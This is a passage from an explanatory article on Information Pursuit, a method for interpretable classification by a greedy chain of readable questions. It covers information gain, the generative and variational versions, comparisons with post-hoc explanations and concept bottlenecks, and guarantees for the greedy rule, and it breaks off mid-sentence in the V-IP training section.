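# Information Pursuit: predictions explained by a short chain of questions, with language and multimodal models writing and answering them

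## Background: predictions that rest on answered questions

Information Pursuit is a method for building classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph or a medical report to one of a fixed set of labels. The part of the program that names the label receives only answers to plain questions about the input. The program selects these questions one at a time from a list that people can read, using the earlier answers to choose each one, until little doubt about the label remains. The questions and answers then serve as the explanation of the prediction. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced the procedure in 1996. Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal, who with others later turned it into a tool for explainable machine learning, compare it to Twenty Questions.

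*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher, a North American songbird. There are 312 yes-or-no questions about visible features to choose from, and 200 possible species. The first five answers establish that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, and that neither its throat nor its upperparts are yellow. Only four species fit these answers, and the model's probability concentrates on them. The sixth answer makes the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole less likely, because they have black breasts. The seventh does the same for the Tropical Kingbird, whose back is greyish, while the flycatcher's is buff. After the ninth answer, the model gives the flycatcher a probability of 99%.

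This appears on the page as a column of questions, green for yes and red for no, beside a heat map with one row of species probabilities per answer. A reader who knows birds can check every line against the photograph and find the row where the probabilities moved the wrong way. Checking matters because the answers about this bird came from a neural network, which was trained on photographs that people had annotated, and the network can be wrong.

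### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Most image classifiers don't offer this kind of explanation. Engineers train one large network to map pixels directly to a label, and it is called a "black box" because nobody can follow the millions of multiplications in between. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, in which a second procedure, run after training, describes what the network did. This is attractive because the network needs no retraining and loses no accuracy.

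A saliency map is the commonest sort for images. It colours each pixel by its apparent importance, in the simplest version by how much the label's score would move if that pixel changed slightly. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, works on any kind of feature. It replaces the network, for one input, by a sum:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

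Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The score $\phi_i$ is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For the input being explained, the scores add up exactly to the network's output. Lundberg and Lee describe $g$ as a separate, simpler model that approximates the original.

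Critics attack that separateness. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation which matched the black box everywhere would make the black box redundant, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an "explanation" that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still describe a computation the model never performed. In her image recognition example, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Each map marks a place in the picture without showing how the network used it.

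Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the worry by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and recomputing the maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. Maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not. The result therefore counts against only some methods, and even that is disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data. On purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed.

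In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on methods such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data, and which treat features separately whenever the model does. For any moderately rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, a person who sees only the scores cannot in general beat random guessing on questions such as "would raising this feature raise the output?" Two networks can have the same scores and behave in opposite ways near the input, because the scores also depend on behaviour at the baseline, which may be far away. Even a feature with a score of zero may be relevant. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that anyone can answer such questions by running the black box many times on altered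 inputs. The case against reading importance scores as explanations is therefore stronger than the case against studying black boxes at all.

Rudin recommends building models that people can read in the first place, which researchers call interpretability by design. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a usable test for this in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that altering one alters the output. The flycatcher chain passes because the answers are the only evidence its final step uses, and changing "yellow belly" from yes to no changes that evidence.

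### Entropy, information gain and divergence

A few terms recur from here on. A query is a fixed, human-readable question about an input, formally a function $q$ that takes an input $x$ to an answer $q(x)$. The query set $Q$ is the list of all queries the model may ask. After $k$ queries the history is the set of pairs

$$S_k = \{(q_1, q_1(x)), \ldots, (q_k, q_k(x))\}$$

and the posterior $P(Y = y \mid S_k)$ is the probability of label $y$ among all inputs that share those answers. The full history at the moment the model stops is the chain. Whether a query set captures enough about the input to predict the label well is a separate matter, and the account of the years 1996 to 2022 states it formally.

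To choose the next query, the model needs a measure of how uncertain it still is. Entropy supplies one:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and $n$ equally likely labels have $\log_2 n$ bits, so 200 equally likely species have about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no answer can remove at most 1 bit on average, so identifying the species with certainty takes at least about 7.6 such questions on average. The nine questions asked about the flycatcher are close to that minimum.

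Mutual information, or information gain, is the drop in entropy that the model can expect from asking $q$. It takes the entropy now and subtracts the average entropy after the answer, weighting each possible answer $a$ by its probability:

$$I(q(X);Y \mid S_k) = H(Y \mid S_k) - \sum_a P(q(X)=a \mid S_k)\; H(Y \mid S_k,\, q(X)=a)$$

A single surprising answer can increase the model's uncertainty about the label, but averaged over the possible answers, uncertainty never increases. The gain is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when the answer and the label are independent given the history. Information Pursuit selects the query with the largest gain, adds the answer to the history and recomputes the gains.

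The last quantity compares two probability distributions over the same labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of $P$ from $R$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{R(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $R$ measures the average extra surprise for someone who believes $R$ when $P$ is true. It is zero when the two agree and generally changes if they are swapped. The information gain of a query equals the KL divergence of the new posterior from the old one, averaged over the possible answers. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, later built a training method on minimizing a KL divergence.

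### Four animals, worked by hand

Suppose an image shows a bison, a tiger, a shark or an eagle, each with probability 1/4. The entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The three questions in the query set are "has fur?" (yes for bison and tiger), "has horns?" (bison only) and "lives in water?" (shark only).

Either answer to "has fur?" leaves two equally likely animals, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the question's information gain is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. For "has horns?", a yes has probability 1/4 and leaves no uncertainty, while a no has probability 3/4 and leaves three equally likely animals, with an entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The expected remaining entropy is about 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits. The expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior gives the same figure. The divergence is 2 bits after a yes and $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.42$ bits after a no, and $\tfrac14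 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.42 \approx 0.81$.

The model therefore asks about fur first, and the other two questions change in value as soon as it has the answer.

| Query | Gain before any answer | Gain after "fur: yes" | Gain after "fur: no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fur? | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Has horns? | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Lives in water? | 0.81 bits | 0 | 1 bit |

If the answer about fur leaves only bison and tiger, "has horns?" separates them, while "lives in water?" is useless because the answer is no for both. If shark and eagle remain, "lives in water?" is the useful question instead. A model that starts with fur therefore always needs two questions. One that starts with horns would need only one for a bison but up to three for the others, an average of 2.25 across the four animals.

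In practice, answers are sometimes wrong. If the answer to "has fur?" is wrong one time in ten, a yes leaves bison and tiger at 45% each and shark and eagle at 5% each, and the question provides only 0.53 bits of information. An error-free "has horns?" would then be the better first question. A question's usefulness depends on its answerer as much as on its wording, which is one reason so much of the later work on Information Pursuit concerns the answerer.

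### A fixed list of concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older method closely related to Information Pursuit. It also predicts from readable answers but does not choose among them. One network $g$ scores the input $x$ on a fixed list of concepts, and a second function $f$ computes the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. For knee x-rays, the researchers used 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For birds, they used 112 visual attributes and a single linear layer as $f$. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one score and see the new prediction.

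On x-rays, the best bottleneck versions had slightly lower error than an ordinary network. On birds, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test images, while a bottleneck whose two parts Koh and colleagues trained separately misidentified 24%. Training both parts together lowered the bottleneck's error to 19.9%, because the concept scores could then shift to suit the label. That freedom also has a drawback. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that learned concepts need not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, a problem related to the leakage covered in the later discussion of guarantees.

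With a linear $f$, the score of label $y$ is a weighted sum of all the concept scores:

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj}\, g_j(x)$$

The explanation is the list of contributions $w_{yj}\,g_j(x)$. In a tutorial, *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal illustrate this with a bison (horns yes, fur yes, wings no, four legs yes). They object that a weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of these two features", that lists of coefficients mean little to people outside the field, and that every image of a class gets the same explanation. The last objection is slightly overstated, since the weights are fixed but the contributions vary with the concept scores. In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) describe the difference more accurately by calling the bottleneck's explanation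 static. It includes every concept at once, even those made redundant by others. In the four-animal case, it would score "lives in water?" for a bison, a question the chain would skip.

The objection about weighted sums applies only to linear bottlenecks. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as $f$ for the x-rays, and Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues reply that this makes the step from concepts to label a black box again. The reply has some force, but it also applies to their own method, which relies on a neural network to get from a chain to a posterior. The chain does, however, provide a shorter list of evidence and a visible posterior after each item.

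### Where questions and answers can come from

Both approaches need someone to write the list of questions, and both need training images labeled with the correct answer to every question. People had already done this work for birds, but not for most other tasks, where two kinds of pretrained model can do it instead.

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. People direct it with a written request, called a prompt. To get queries for a new task, a researcher can ask the model for the most important features for recognising each label, such as "ship", then merge the lists and remove duplicates. The model can also answer queries, as long as the input is text, such as a radiologist's report.

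*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another part does the same for a phrase, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and phrase belong together. The similarity between them is the CLIP score. CLIP can classify images without any training examples for the task by picking the label whose wording scores highest, and it can also score an image against any phrase in a query set. But a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the answer is yes or no. Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal give the example of a photograph of a bison, which CLIP matches to the word "mammal" with a score of about 0.24.

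## 1996 to 2022: choosing questions by information gain

Information Pursuit began as a way to search an image without examining all of it. Geman and Jedynak (1996), in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*, tracked highways in SPOT satellite images with ten-metre resolution. The label was the road's position, and each query was a filter that measured how much a small piece of the image looked like a short stretch of road. At each step, their program applied the filter expected to lower the entropy of the road's position most, then updated the probabilities. Given a starting point and direction, it tracked highways in southern France for about 100 kilometres without manual help.

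The probabilities are the hard part. To compute the gain of a query, the program must know how likely each answer is under each label, given every answer so far. With 312 yes-or-no queries there are $2^{312}$ possible sets of answers, and no collection of examples covers more than a sliver of them. Geman and Jedynak assumed, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues note, that the answers are independent of one another once the label is known. The probability of a whole history is then a product:

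$$P(S_k \mid Y=y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(q_i(X)=q_i(x) \mid Y=y)$$

For 200 bird species and 312 queries this takes 62,400 numbers, one for each pair of species and query.

A model that assumes independence can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two species are equally likely, and the answer to "yellow belly?" is yes for 90% of the first and 10% of the second. A yes raises the probability of the first species to 90%. A second question, "yellow underside?", always has the same answer as the first, so it adds no information, but the model counts the evidence again and raises the probability to 98.8%. An inflated posterior can lead the program to ask the wrong next question or stop too soon.

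Jahangiri, Yörük and colleagues (2017), in *Information Pursuit*, gave the method its present name and used it on photographs of dining tables. The unknown was the whole layout: which plates, glasses, utensils and bottles are on the table, and where. A typical query asked whether a plate was visible in a certain square of the image, and there were 1,036 overlapping squares in four sizes. Neural networks supplied the answers. Since networks make mistakes, Jahangiri and colleagues kept the true answer $Y_q$ apart from the network's output $X_q$. With $Y_Q$ for all the true answers and $E$ for the outputs so far, the gain of a query is

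$$I(X_q; Y_Q \mid E) = H(X_q \mid E) - H(X_q \mid Y_Q, E)$$

The first term is large when the output is hard to predict. Once the program has found a skyscraper, asking whether the scene is urban is of little use because the answer is easy to predict. The second term is small when the network is reliable. A fairly unreliable network can still be worth running if its output is unpredictable enough.

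To make this computable, Jahangiri and colleagues assume that, given the true answers, the networks' outputs are independent and each depends only on the true answer to its own query. This assumption is milder than it would be if the target were a single label, because a separate model of table settings links the true answers. A fork can still make a nearby plate more likely, and only the errors have to be unrelated. Even unrelated errors are doubtful for squares that overlap by 75%, since one patch of glare could cause errors in several of them. They report accurate decisions from a small fraction of the squares, with the search moving from coarse to fine without being programmed to.

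### Explanation as an optimisation problem

Each query in these searches took computing time. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead considered the effort each query adds to reading an explanation. They wanted explanations to be concise and also sufficient, meaning that the prediction depends only on the listed answers.

The query set must first be capable of carrying the prediction. A query set $Q$ is sufficient for the label $Y$ if, for every input $x$ and label $y$,

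$$p(y \mid x) = p\big(y \mid \{x' : q(x') = q(x)\ \text{for all } q \in Q\}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of $y$ among all inputs that share all of $x$'s answers. So if two inputs have the same answer to every question in $Q$, each label must be equally probable for both. The three questions about the bison, tiger, shark and eagle form a sufficient query set. Without "has horns?" the set is insufficient, because the bison and the tiger would have the same answers.

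A strategy $\pi$ maps each history to the next query or to a signal to stop. Its first query is the same for every input, since the history is still empty. Let $\text{expl}^\pi(x)$ be the chain that the strategy produces for $x$, and $|\text{expl}^\pi(x)|$ the explanation length, the number of queries in that chain. The problem is then

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\text{expl}^\pi(X)|\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(Y\mid X)\,\|\,p(Y\mid \text{expl}^\pi(X))\big)\big] \le \epsilon$$

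In words, the average chain should be as short as possible, provided that the posterior from the chain stays within $\epsilon$, on average, of the posterior from the complete input. The constraint is equivalent to

$$I(X;Y) - I(\text{expl}^\pi(X);Y) \le \epsilon$$

so the chains may lose at most $\epsilon$ bits of what the input reveals about the label. This is an average over inputs, and the chain for one particular photograph can lose more.

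Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic query set. With 312 yes-or-no queries, there are about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ strategies that ask exactly three questions: 312 choices for the first, 311 for each of the two possible seconds, and 310 for each of the four possible thirds. The problem is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore use the greedy rule from 1996 and always ask the query with the largest gain given the history. They show that the information in a chain equals the sum of the gains along it, so taking the largest gain at every step is a natural choice. This may not produce the largest sum, though, because a query with a small gain now can make a later query's gain much larger.

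The basic stopping condition is that no remaining query has a gain above $\epsilon$. This must hold after $L$ queries and continue to hold while the program asks $T$ more:

$$\max_{q \in Q} I(q(X);Y \mid S_m) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for } m = L, L+1, \ldots, L+T$$

Where the input fully determines the label, they use a simpler condition: the program stops once one label's posterior reaches $1-\epsilon$, again with an optional waiting period. They pick $T$ by cross-validation, comparing values on data kept out of training.

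### Estimating the gains

An ordinary decision tree also chooses questions by information gain, which it estimates by counting the training examples that match the answers so far. These examples soon run out: the largest dataset in the 2022 paper has 132,508 news items, and 17 questions that each halve the remaining items would leave about one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the counting with a generative model, which represents how answers and labels occur together and can also give probabilities for combinations missing from the data. This version of the method is now called G-IP.

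The generative model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that communicate through a hidden vector $z$. It assumes

$$p(Q(x), z, y) = p(y)\,p(z) \prod_{q \in Q} p(q(x) \mid z, y)$$

where $Q(x)$ stands for all the answers about $x$. The answers are now independent given the label and $z$ together, and $z$ can absorb other things that link them, such as lighting or camera position. One network, the decoder, takes $z$ and $y$ and computes the probability of each answer. The encoder works in the other direction and estimates which values of $z$ could lie behind a set of answers. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the answers in the data, and penalises the encoder when its estimates stray far from a standard Gaussian distribution.

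To choose the first query, the program draws many values of $z$ from that Gaussian and averages the decoder's probabilities. This gives a table for each query, with a probability for every combination of answer and label, from which the program calculates the gain. Once there are answers, $z$ must also fit the history. The program finds fitting values by Langevin sampling, separately for each label $y$:

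$$z^{(i+1)} = z^{(i)} + \eta\,\nabla_z \log p(z, S_k \mid y) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\zeta^{(i+1)}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\zeta$ is random Gaussian noise. The middle term moves $z$ towards values that make the observed answers more probable. On its own it would end at a single best fit, and the noise keeps $z$ wandering, so that it visits other plausible values roughly as often as their probability warrants. The program averages the decoder's probabilities over these visits, recalculates every gain and updates the posterior by Bayes' rule:

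$$p(y \mid S_k) \propto p(q_k(x) \mid y, S_{k-1})\; p(y \mid S_{k-1})$$

It repeats all this after every answer, with 10,000 to 12,000 samples each time, a burden that the trained querier of 2023 removed.

### The 2022 experiments

Three of the five tasks use small black-and-white images of handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and items of clothing (FashionMNIST). Each query is a position in the image, and its answer is the 3×3 patch of pixels at that position. For one picture of a 6, the first patch is near the centre and contains a vertical stroke, which moves most of the probability to the digit 1. The next patch, about three pixels lower, contains a horizontal stroke, and the probability shifts to 2, 3, 6 and 8. After four patches, the model gives the digit 6 a probability of more than 90%.

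Human annotations of the 312 bird attributes were very noisy, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority answer for that species. They trained a network on these answers and then fitted the autoencoder to the network's output, so that the model could allow for the network's errors. Because of the majority vote, a photograph of a yellow-bellied species counts as a "yes" in training even if a branch hides the belly, so an answer in the chain may describe the species better than it describes the picture.

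The fifth task is to assign items from HuffPost, an American news site, to one of ten topics. Each query asks whether a certain word occurs in the headline or the short description below it.

| Task | Average explanation length | Accuracy of Information Pursuit | Accuracy with all answers | Decision tree | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| KMNIST | 12.9 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 78.0% | 98.8% |
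| FashionMNIST | 14.5 | 85.6% | 87.6% | 80.8% | 96.7% |
| Birds | 14.7 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| HuffPost topics | 199.3 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 63.0% | 86.5% |

Information Pursuit was between 5 and 13 percentage points more accurate than a decision tree with the same queries. It was less accurate than the best black-box models because it stopped early and was restricted to the answers to its queries. On birds, stopping early lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points, while restricting the model to the 312 attributes lowered it by about 6. A neural network that received all the attribute answers did no better than the autoencoder, so the loss came from the questions or their answers. On HuffPost, the restriction lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points, because a list of words ignores their order. That query set is probably far from sufficient by the definition above.

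The posteriors may also be inaccurate. On the three image tasks, the program stopped when one label's probability reached 99%. If these probabilities were accurate, about one in a hundred predictions made at that point would be wrong, but on FashionMNIST roughly one in seven was wrong.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then compared their chains with two post-hoc methods. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by adding up the network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. For each image where Information Pursuit asked about $L$ patches, they took the $L$ patches with the highest average scores under each of the other methods and had an autoencoder predict the label from those patches alone.

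| Source of the patches | MNIST | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Pursuit | 96.8% | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78.5% | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| DeepSHAP | 88.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |

DeepSHAP won on FashionMNIST, and its 88.4% exceeds the 87.6% that the autoencoder reached with every patch. This is probably because the post-hoc methods have access to the whole image and the network's prediction before they score any patch. They can favour patches that support the predicted label, so the selection itself carries information about that label. The test is also biased towards Information Pursuit, because the autoencoder used for scoring is the type of model that Information Pursuit uses to pick its patches. The test measures how well a few patches predict the label according to an autoencoder. It doesn't measure whether a saliency map faithfully describes the network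 it was made for.

### What counts as short

Explanations get shorter when each query can reveal more. On MNIST, Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed an average of 21.1 queries with single pixels, 9.6 with 2×2 patches, 5.2 with 3×3 patches and 4.6 with 4×4 patches, while the number of pixels revealed rose from 21 to 55. A single query that returned the entire image would give an explanation of length 1 but explain nothing. The researchers chose 3×3 patches because a patch of that size shows a recognisable edge or stroke. The formal problem doesn't account for what readers can recognise, so this choice required judgement.

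The HuffPost explanations, at an average of 199.3 queries, are the hardest to call short. The query set has 1,000 words, and an average item contains only 8.6 of them, so almost every answer is "no". In one example, the program asks 125 questions. The first "yes", for "eat", suggests food or wellness, and later ones for "visit", "york" and "bar" lead to the correct topic, travel. A reader could identify the topic faster from the headline. Ten topics have an entropy of at most about 3.3 bits, so over about 199 questions the average answer contributes less than 0.02 bits.

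"Short" in the formal problem means as short as the query set allows. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present the long chains as a strength, since no ordinary decision tree could grow so deep. They sensibly show the reader only the 20 answers that changed the posterior most, but the model computed its prediction from all 125, including many that each gave only slight evidence against something. They selected the 20 afterwards and do not test whether those answers alone would produce the same prediction. In this respect the abridged chain is closer to a post-hoc explanation than the full chain is.

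### How good the greedy rule is

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the greedy rule is near-optimal when the input determines the label and the query set contains every possible yes-or-no question about the label, such as "is it one of these 73 species?" for any 73 species. Its explanations then average between $H(Y)$ and $H(Y)+1$ questions. No strategy can average fewer than $H(Y)$, so the greedy rule asks at most one more question on average than the best strategy. It comes this close because each question's information gain equals the entropy of its answer, so the rule picks the question for which yes and no are closest to equally likely.

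An interpretable query set never has a question for every subset of the labels, because two hundred species have $2^{200}$ subsets and few of them correspond to something visible on a bird. Chattopadhyay and colleagues called a guarantee for restricted query sets an open problem. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) reviews the earlier results, which were discouraging. In 1985 Loveland constructed cases in which the greedy rule needs at least $|\mathcal{Y}|/16$ times as many questions as the best strategy, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. For 200 labels, that is at least 12.5 times as many.

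The 2024 paper explains why practice is usually kinder. It assumes that the label determines every answer and that, until the label is known, there is always a question whose probability of a yes lies within $\delta$ of one half. The greedy rule then needs on average at most

$$\frac{H(Y)}{h(\tfrac12 + \delta)}$$

questions, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ of a yes. On the bird data $\delta$ was 0.22, which gives a bound of 8.93 questions. The greedy rule actually took 7.70, hardly more than the entropy of 7.64. An older bound that makes no assumption about the questions allowed 162. So with perfect answers, greed costs next to nothing on birds. The drawback is that nobody knows $\delta$ for a new query set before running the procedure.

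If each answer is wrong independently with probability $\alpha$, Chattopadhyay and colleagues obtain a bound of $H(Y)/(h(\tfrac12+\delta)-h(\alpha))$. If one answer in ten were wrong and $\delta$ stayed at 0.22, the bound for the birds would rise from 8.9 to about 20. The 2022 system, which used a neural network to answer questions and had a different stopping condition, averaged 14.7 questions.

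Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Information Maximization*, studied persistent noise, where asking the same question again brings the same wrong answer. Neural answerers usually err in this way, because a fixed network gives the same output for the same image each time. The paper proved that the greedy rule gathers close to the maximum information possible in a fixed number of tests, as long as the noise leaves the true answers distinguishable enough, a condition it calls separability. It also gave examples with too little separability in which the rule fails to select informative tests at all. In one noisy case, where the task is to locate a target, the greedy rule can be optimal over the whole series of questions, as Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) showed in *Twenty questions with noise*. Their setting again allows a very rich choice of questions, because one can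 ask whether the target lies in any union of intervals on a line.

### Two answers that are worthless alone

The plainest failure involves no noise. Let $A$ and $B$ be the answers to two yes-or-no questions, each yes with probability 1/2 and independent of the other. Let the label be their exclusive-or, so that $Y$ is 1 if exactly one of them is yes and 0 otherwise. If $A$ is yes, then $Y$ is 1 when $B$ is no, which has probability 1/2. The same holds if $A$ is no. Knowing $A$ alone therefore leaves the label at 50:50, and so does knowing $B$ alone, yet the two together settle it:

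$$I(A;Y) = I(B;Y) = 0, \qquad I(B;Y \mid A) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

At the start, every query has zero gain, so a program that stops when no query has a gain above $\epsilon$ stops immediately. Its chain is empty and its prediction is no better than chance, although two questions would have been enough.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce the waiting period $T$ because of this case. With $T = 1$, the program must ask one more question before it may stop. After it asks for $A$, $B$ provides a full bit of information, so the program continues. The condition on the posterior also prevents the premature stop, because neither label's probability exceeds 50% at that point.

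Both remedies keep the program asking questions but don't help it choose them. Suppose the two useful questions are among 310 others that have nothing to do with the label. All 312 gains start at zero, so the program picks at random and takes about 104 questions on average to find one of the useful two. The other then has the highest gain, for a total of about 105 questions where the best strategy needs two. A shorter waiting period would usually end the search before then. The problem gets worse if some of the 310 are weakly informative, because the greedy rule always picks a question with a gain of 0.03 bits over one with a gain of zero.

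This does not contradict the 2024 bound, which requires the label to determine each answer. Here, knowing that exactly one answer is yes does not reveal which one. The example is not especially unusual, since the tutorial by Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal uses the same rule, "exactly one of these two features", to criticize linear concept bottlenecks. A chain can express that rule once both answers are in the history, but greedy selection gives no preference to the questions that supply them.

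Scoring questions in pairs would solve the two-answer case, but 312 questions would require comparing 48,516 pairs, and pairwise scoring would still miss a label that depends on three answers in the same way. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning* (2016) instead replaces information gain with a substitute score that accounts for dependencies between tests. Its method, ECED, has proven guarantees for correlated and noisy tests.

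## 2023: training a network to choose the next question

G-IP, the generative version of Information Pursuit, was too slow for most uses. Because of its sampling, it took 47 seconds on a GPU server to choose one patch of an MNIST digit, and a run over the 10,000 test digits took a few weeks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of this work was unnecessary. At each step, the program only has to find the query with the largest gain, which it can do without computing the gains themselves or modeling how all the answers occur together. Variational Information Pursuit, or V-IP, trains a network to pick that query directly.

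### The objective

V-IP has two parts. The querier $g$ maps a history to the next query, and the predictor $f$ maps a history to a posterior over the labels. In each training step, the program takes an input $X$ and a partial history $S$, lets the querier choose a query $q = g(S)$, and adds the answer to the history. The predictor then computes a posterior $\hat P$ from the extended history. The objective compares this posterior with the one that the complete input would justify:

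$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,S}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,\hat P(Y\mid q(X),S)\big)\Big]$$

$P(Y \mid X)$ is unknown, but the training examples have labels, so in practice the program minimizes the cross-entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gives to the true label, averaged over the examples. On average this exceeds the KL divergence by $H(Y \mid X)$, which doesn't depend on either network, so the two objectives have the same solution.

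### Why the best querier follows the greedy rule

The objective doesn't mention information gain, which appears only when one fixes a single history $s$ and considers all the inputs that share its answers. For these inputs, the expected divergence splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\mid s}\big[D_{KL}(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,\hat P(Y\mid q(X),s))\big] = I(X;Y\mid q(X),s) + \mathbb{E}_{X\mid s}\big[D_{KL}(P(Y\mid q(X),s)\,\|\,\hat P(Y\mid q(X),s))\big]$$

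The first term is the information about the label that the full input would still add after the new answer. No predictor can avoid this loss, because it receives only the answers. The second term is the predictor's own error, the distance between its posterior and the correct one.

The answer $q(X)$ is a function of $X$, so anyone who knows $X$ also knows the answer. What $X$ can still add after the answer is therefore the information in $X$ minus the information in the answer:

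$$I(X;Y\mid q(X),s) = I(X;Y\mid s) - I(q(X);Y\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the previous equation gives the loss at history $s$:

$$\text{loss}(s,q) = I(X;Y\mid s) \;-\; I(q(X);Y\mid s) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{X\mid s}\big[D_{KL}(P(Y\mid q(X),s)\,\|\,\hat P(Y\mid q(X),s))\big]$$

The first term is the same for every query, and the last term is zero for a perfect predictor. The rest is the negative of the information gain, so the query with the largest gain minimizes the loss. This is the query the greedy rule chooses.

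The constant is 2 bits for the four equally likely animals from the background section when the history is empty. Asking "has fur?" gives a loss of $2 - 1 = 1$ bit, and asking "has horns?" gives $2 - 0.81 = 1.19$ bits, so a querier that minimizes the loss learns to ask about fur.

The proof assumes that the querier and predictor can represent any function, and that every history that occurs when the program runs has a positive probability in training. If a history never occurs in training, the objective contains no term for it, so the querier can choose any question there without penalty. Real networks have limited capacity and use the same weights for all histories. They cannot minimize every term separately, so training favors the histories that are common in it.

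An imperfect predictor can also change the choice of query. Suppose that after a yes to "has fur?" the predictor gives the bison and the tiger 40% each instead of the correct 50%, and that after a no it does the same for the shark and the eagle. This error adds $\log_2(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.32$ bits to the loss for "has fur?", raising it to 1.32 bits. If the predictor handles answers about horns correctly, the querier will learn to ask about horns first, although fur has the larger gain. A trained querier therefore picks the query that helps its own predictor most, which is the most informative query only if the predictor is accurate.

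Perfect training would still only reproduce the greedy rule, including its failure on answers that are informative only in combination.

### How the training works

A history can have any length, but most networks need an input of fixed size. For the birds, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a vector with 312 entries, one per query: 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for a question that the program hasn't asked. For the digits, the input is the black-and-white image with all unrevealed pixels at zero. Adding an answer is then simple arithmetic:

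$$S_{k+1} = S_k + z \odot x$$

Here $x$ is the vector of all answers, $z$ has a 1 at the chosen query and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The researchers also tried networks that take the history as a set of question-answer pairs, but on the bird data, these networks needed more queries to reach the same accuracy.

The querier computes a score for every query, and the program takes the highest. This choice is an obstacle to training. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when the weights change slightly, and a slight change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. V-IP gets around this with a straight-through softmax estimator. In the forward direction the choice stays discrete, and the predictor receives one real answer. In the backward direction, the program pretends that the choice had been a softmax,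 a smooth function that turns the scores $a$ into positive weights adding up to 1:

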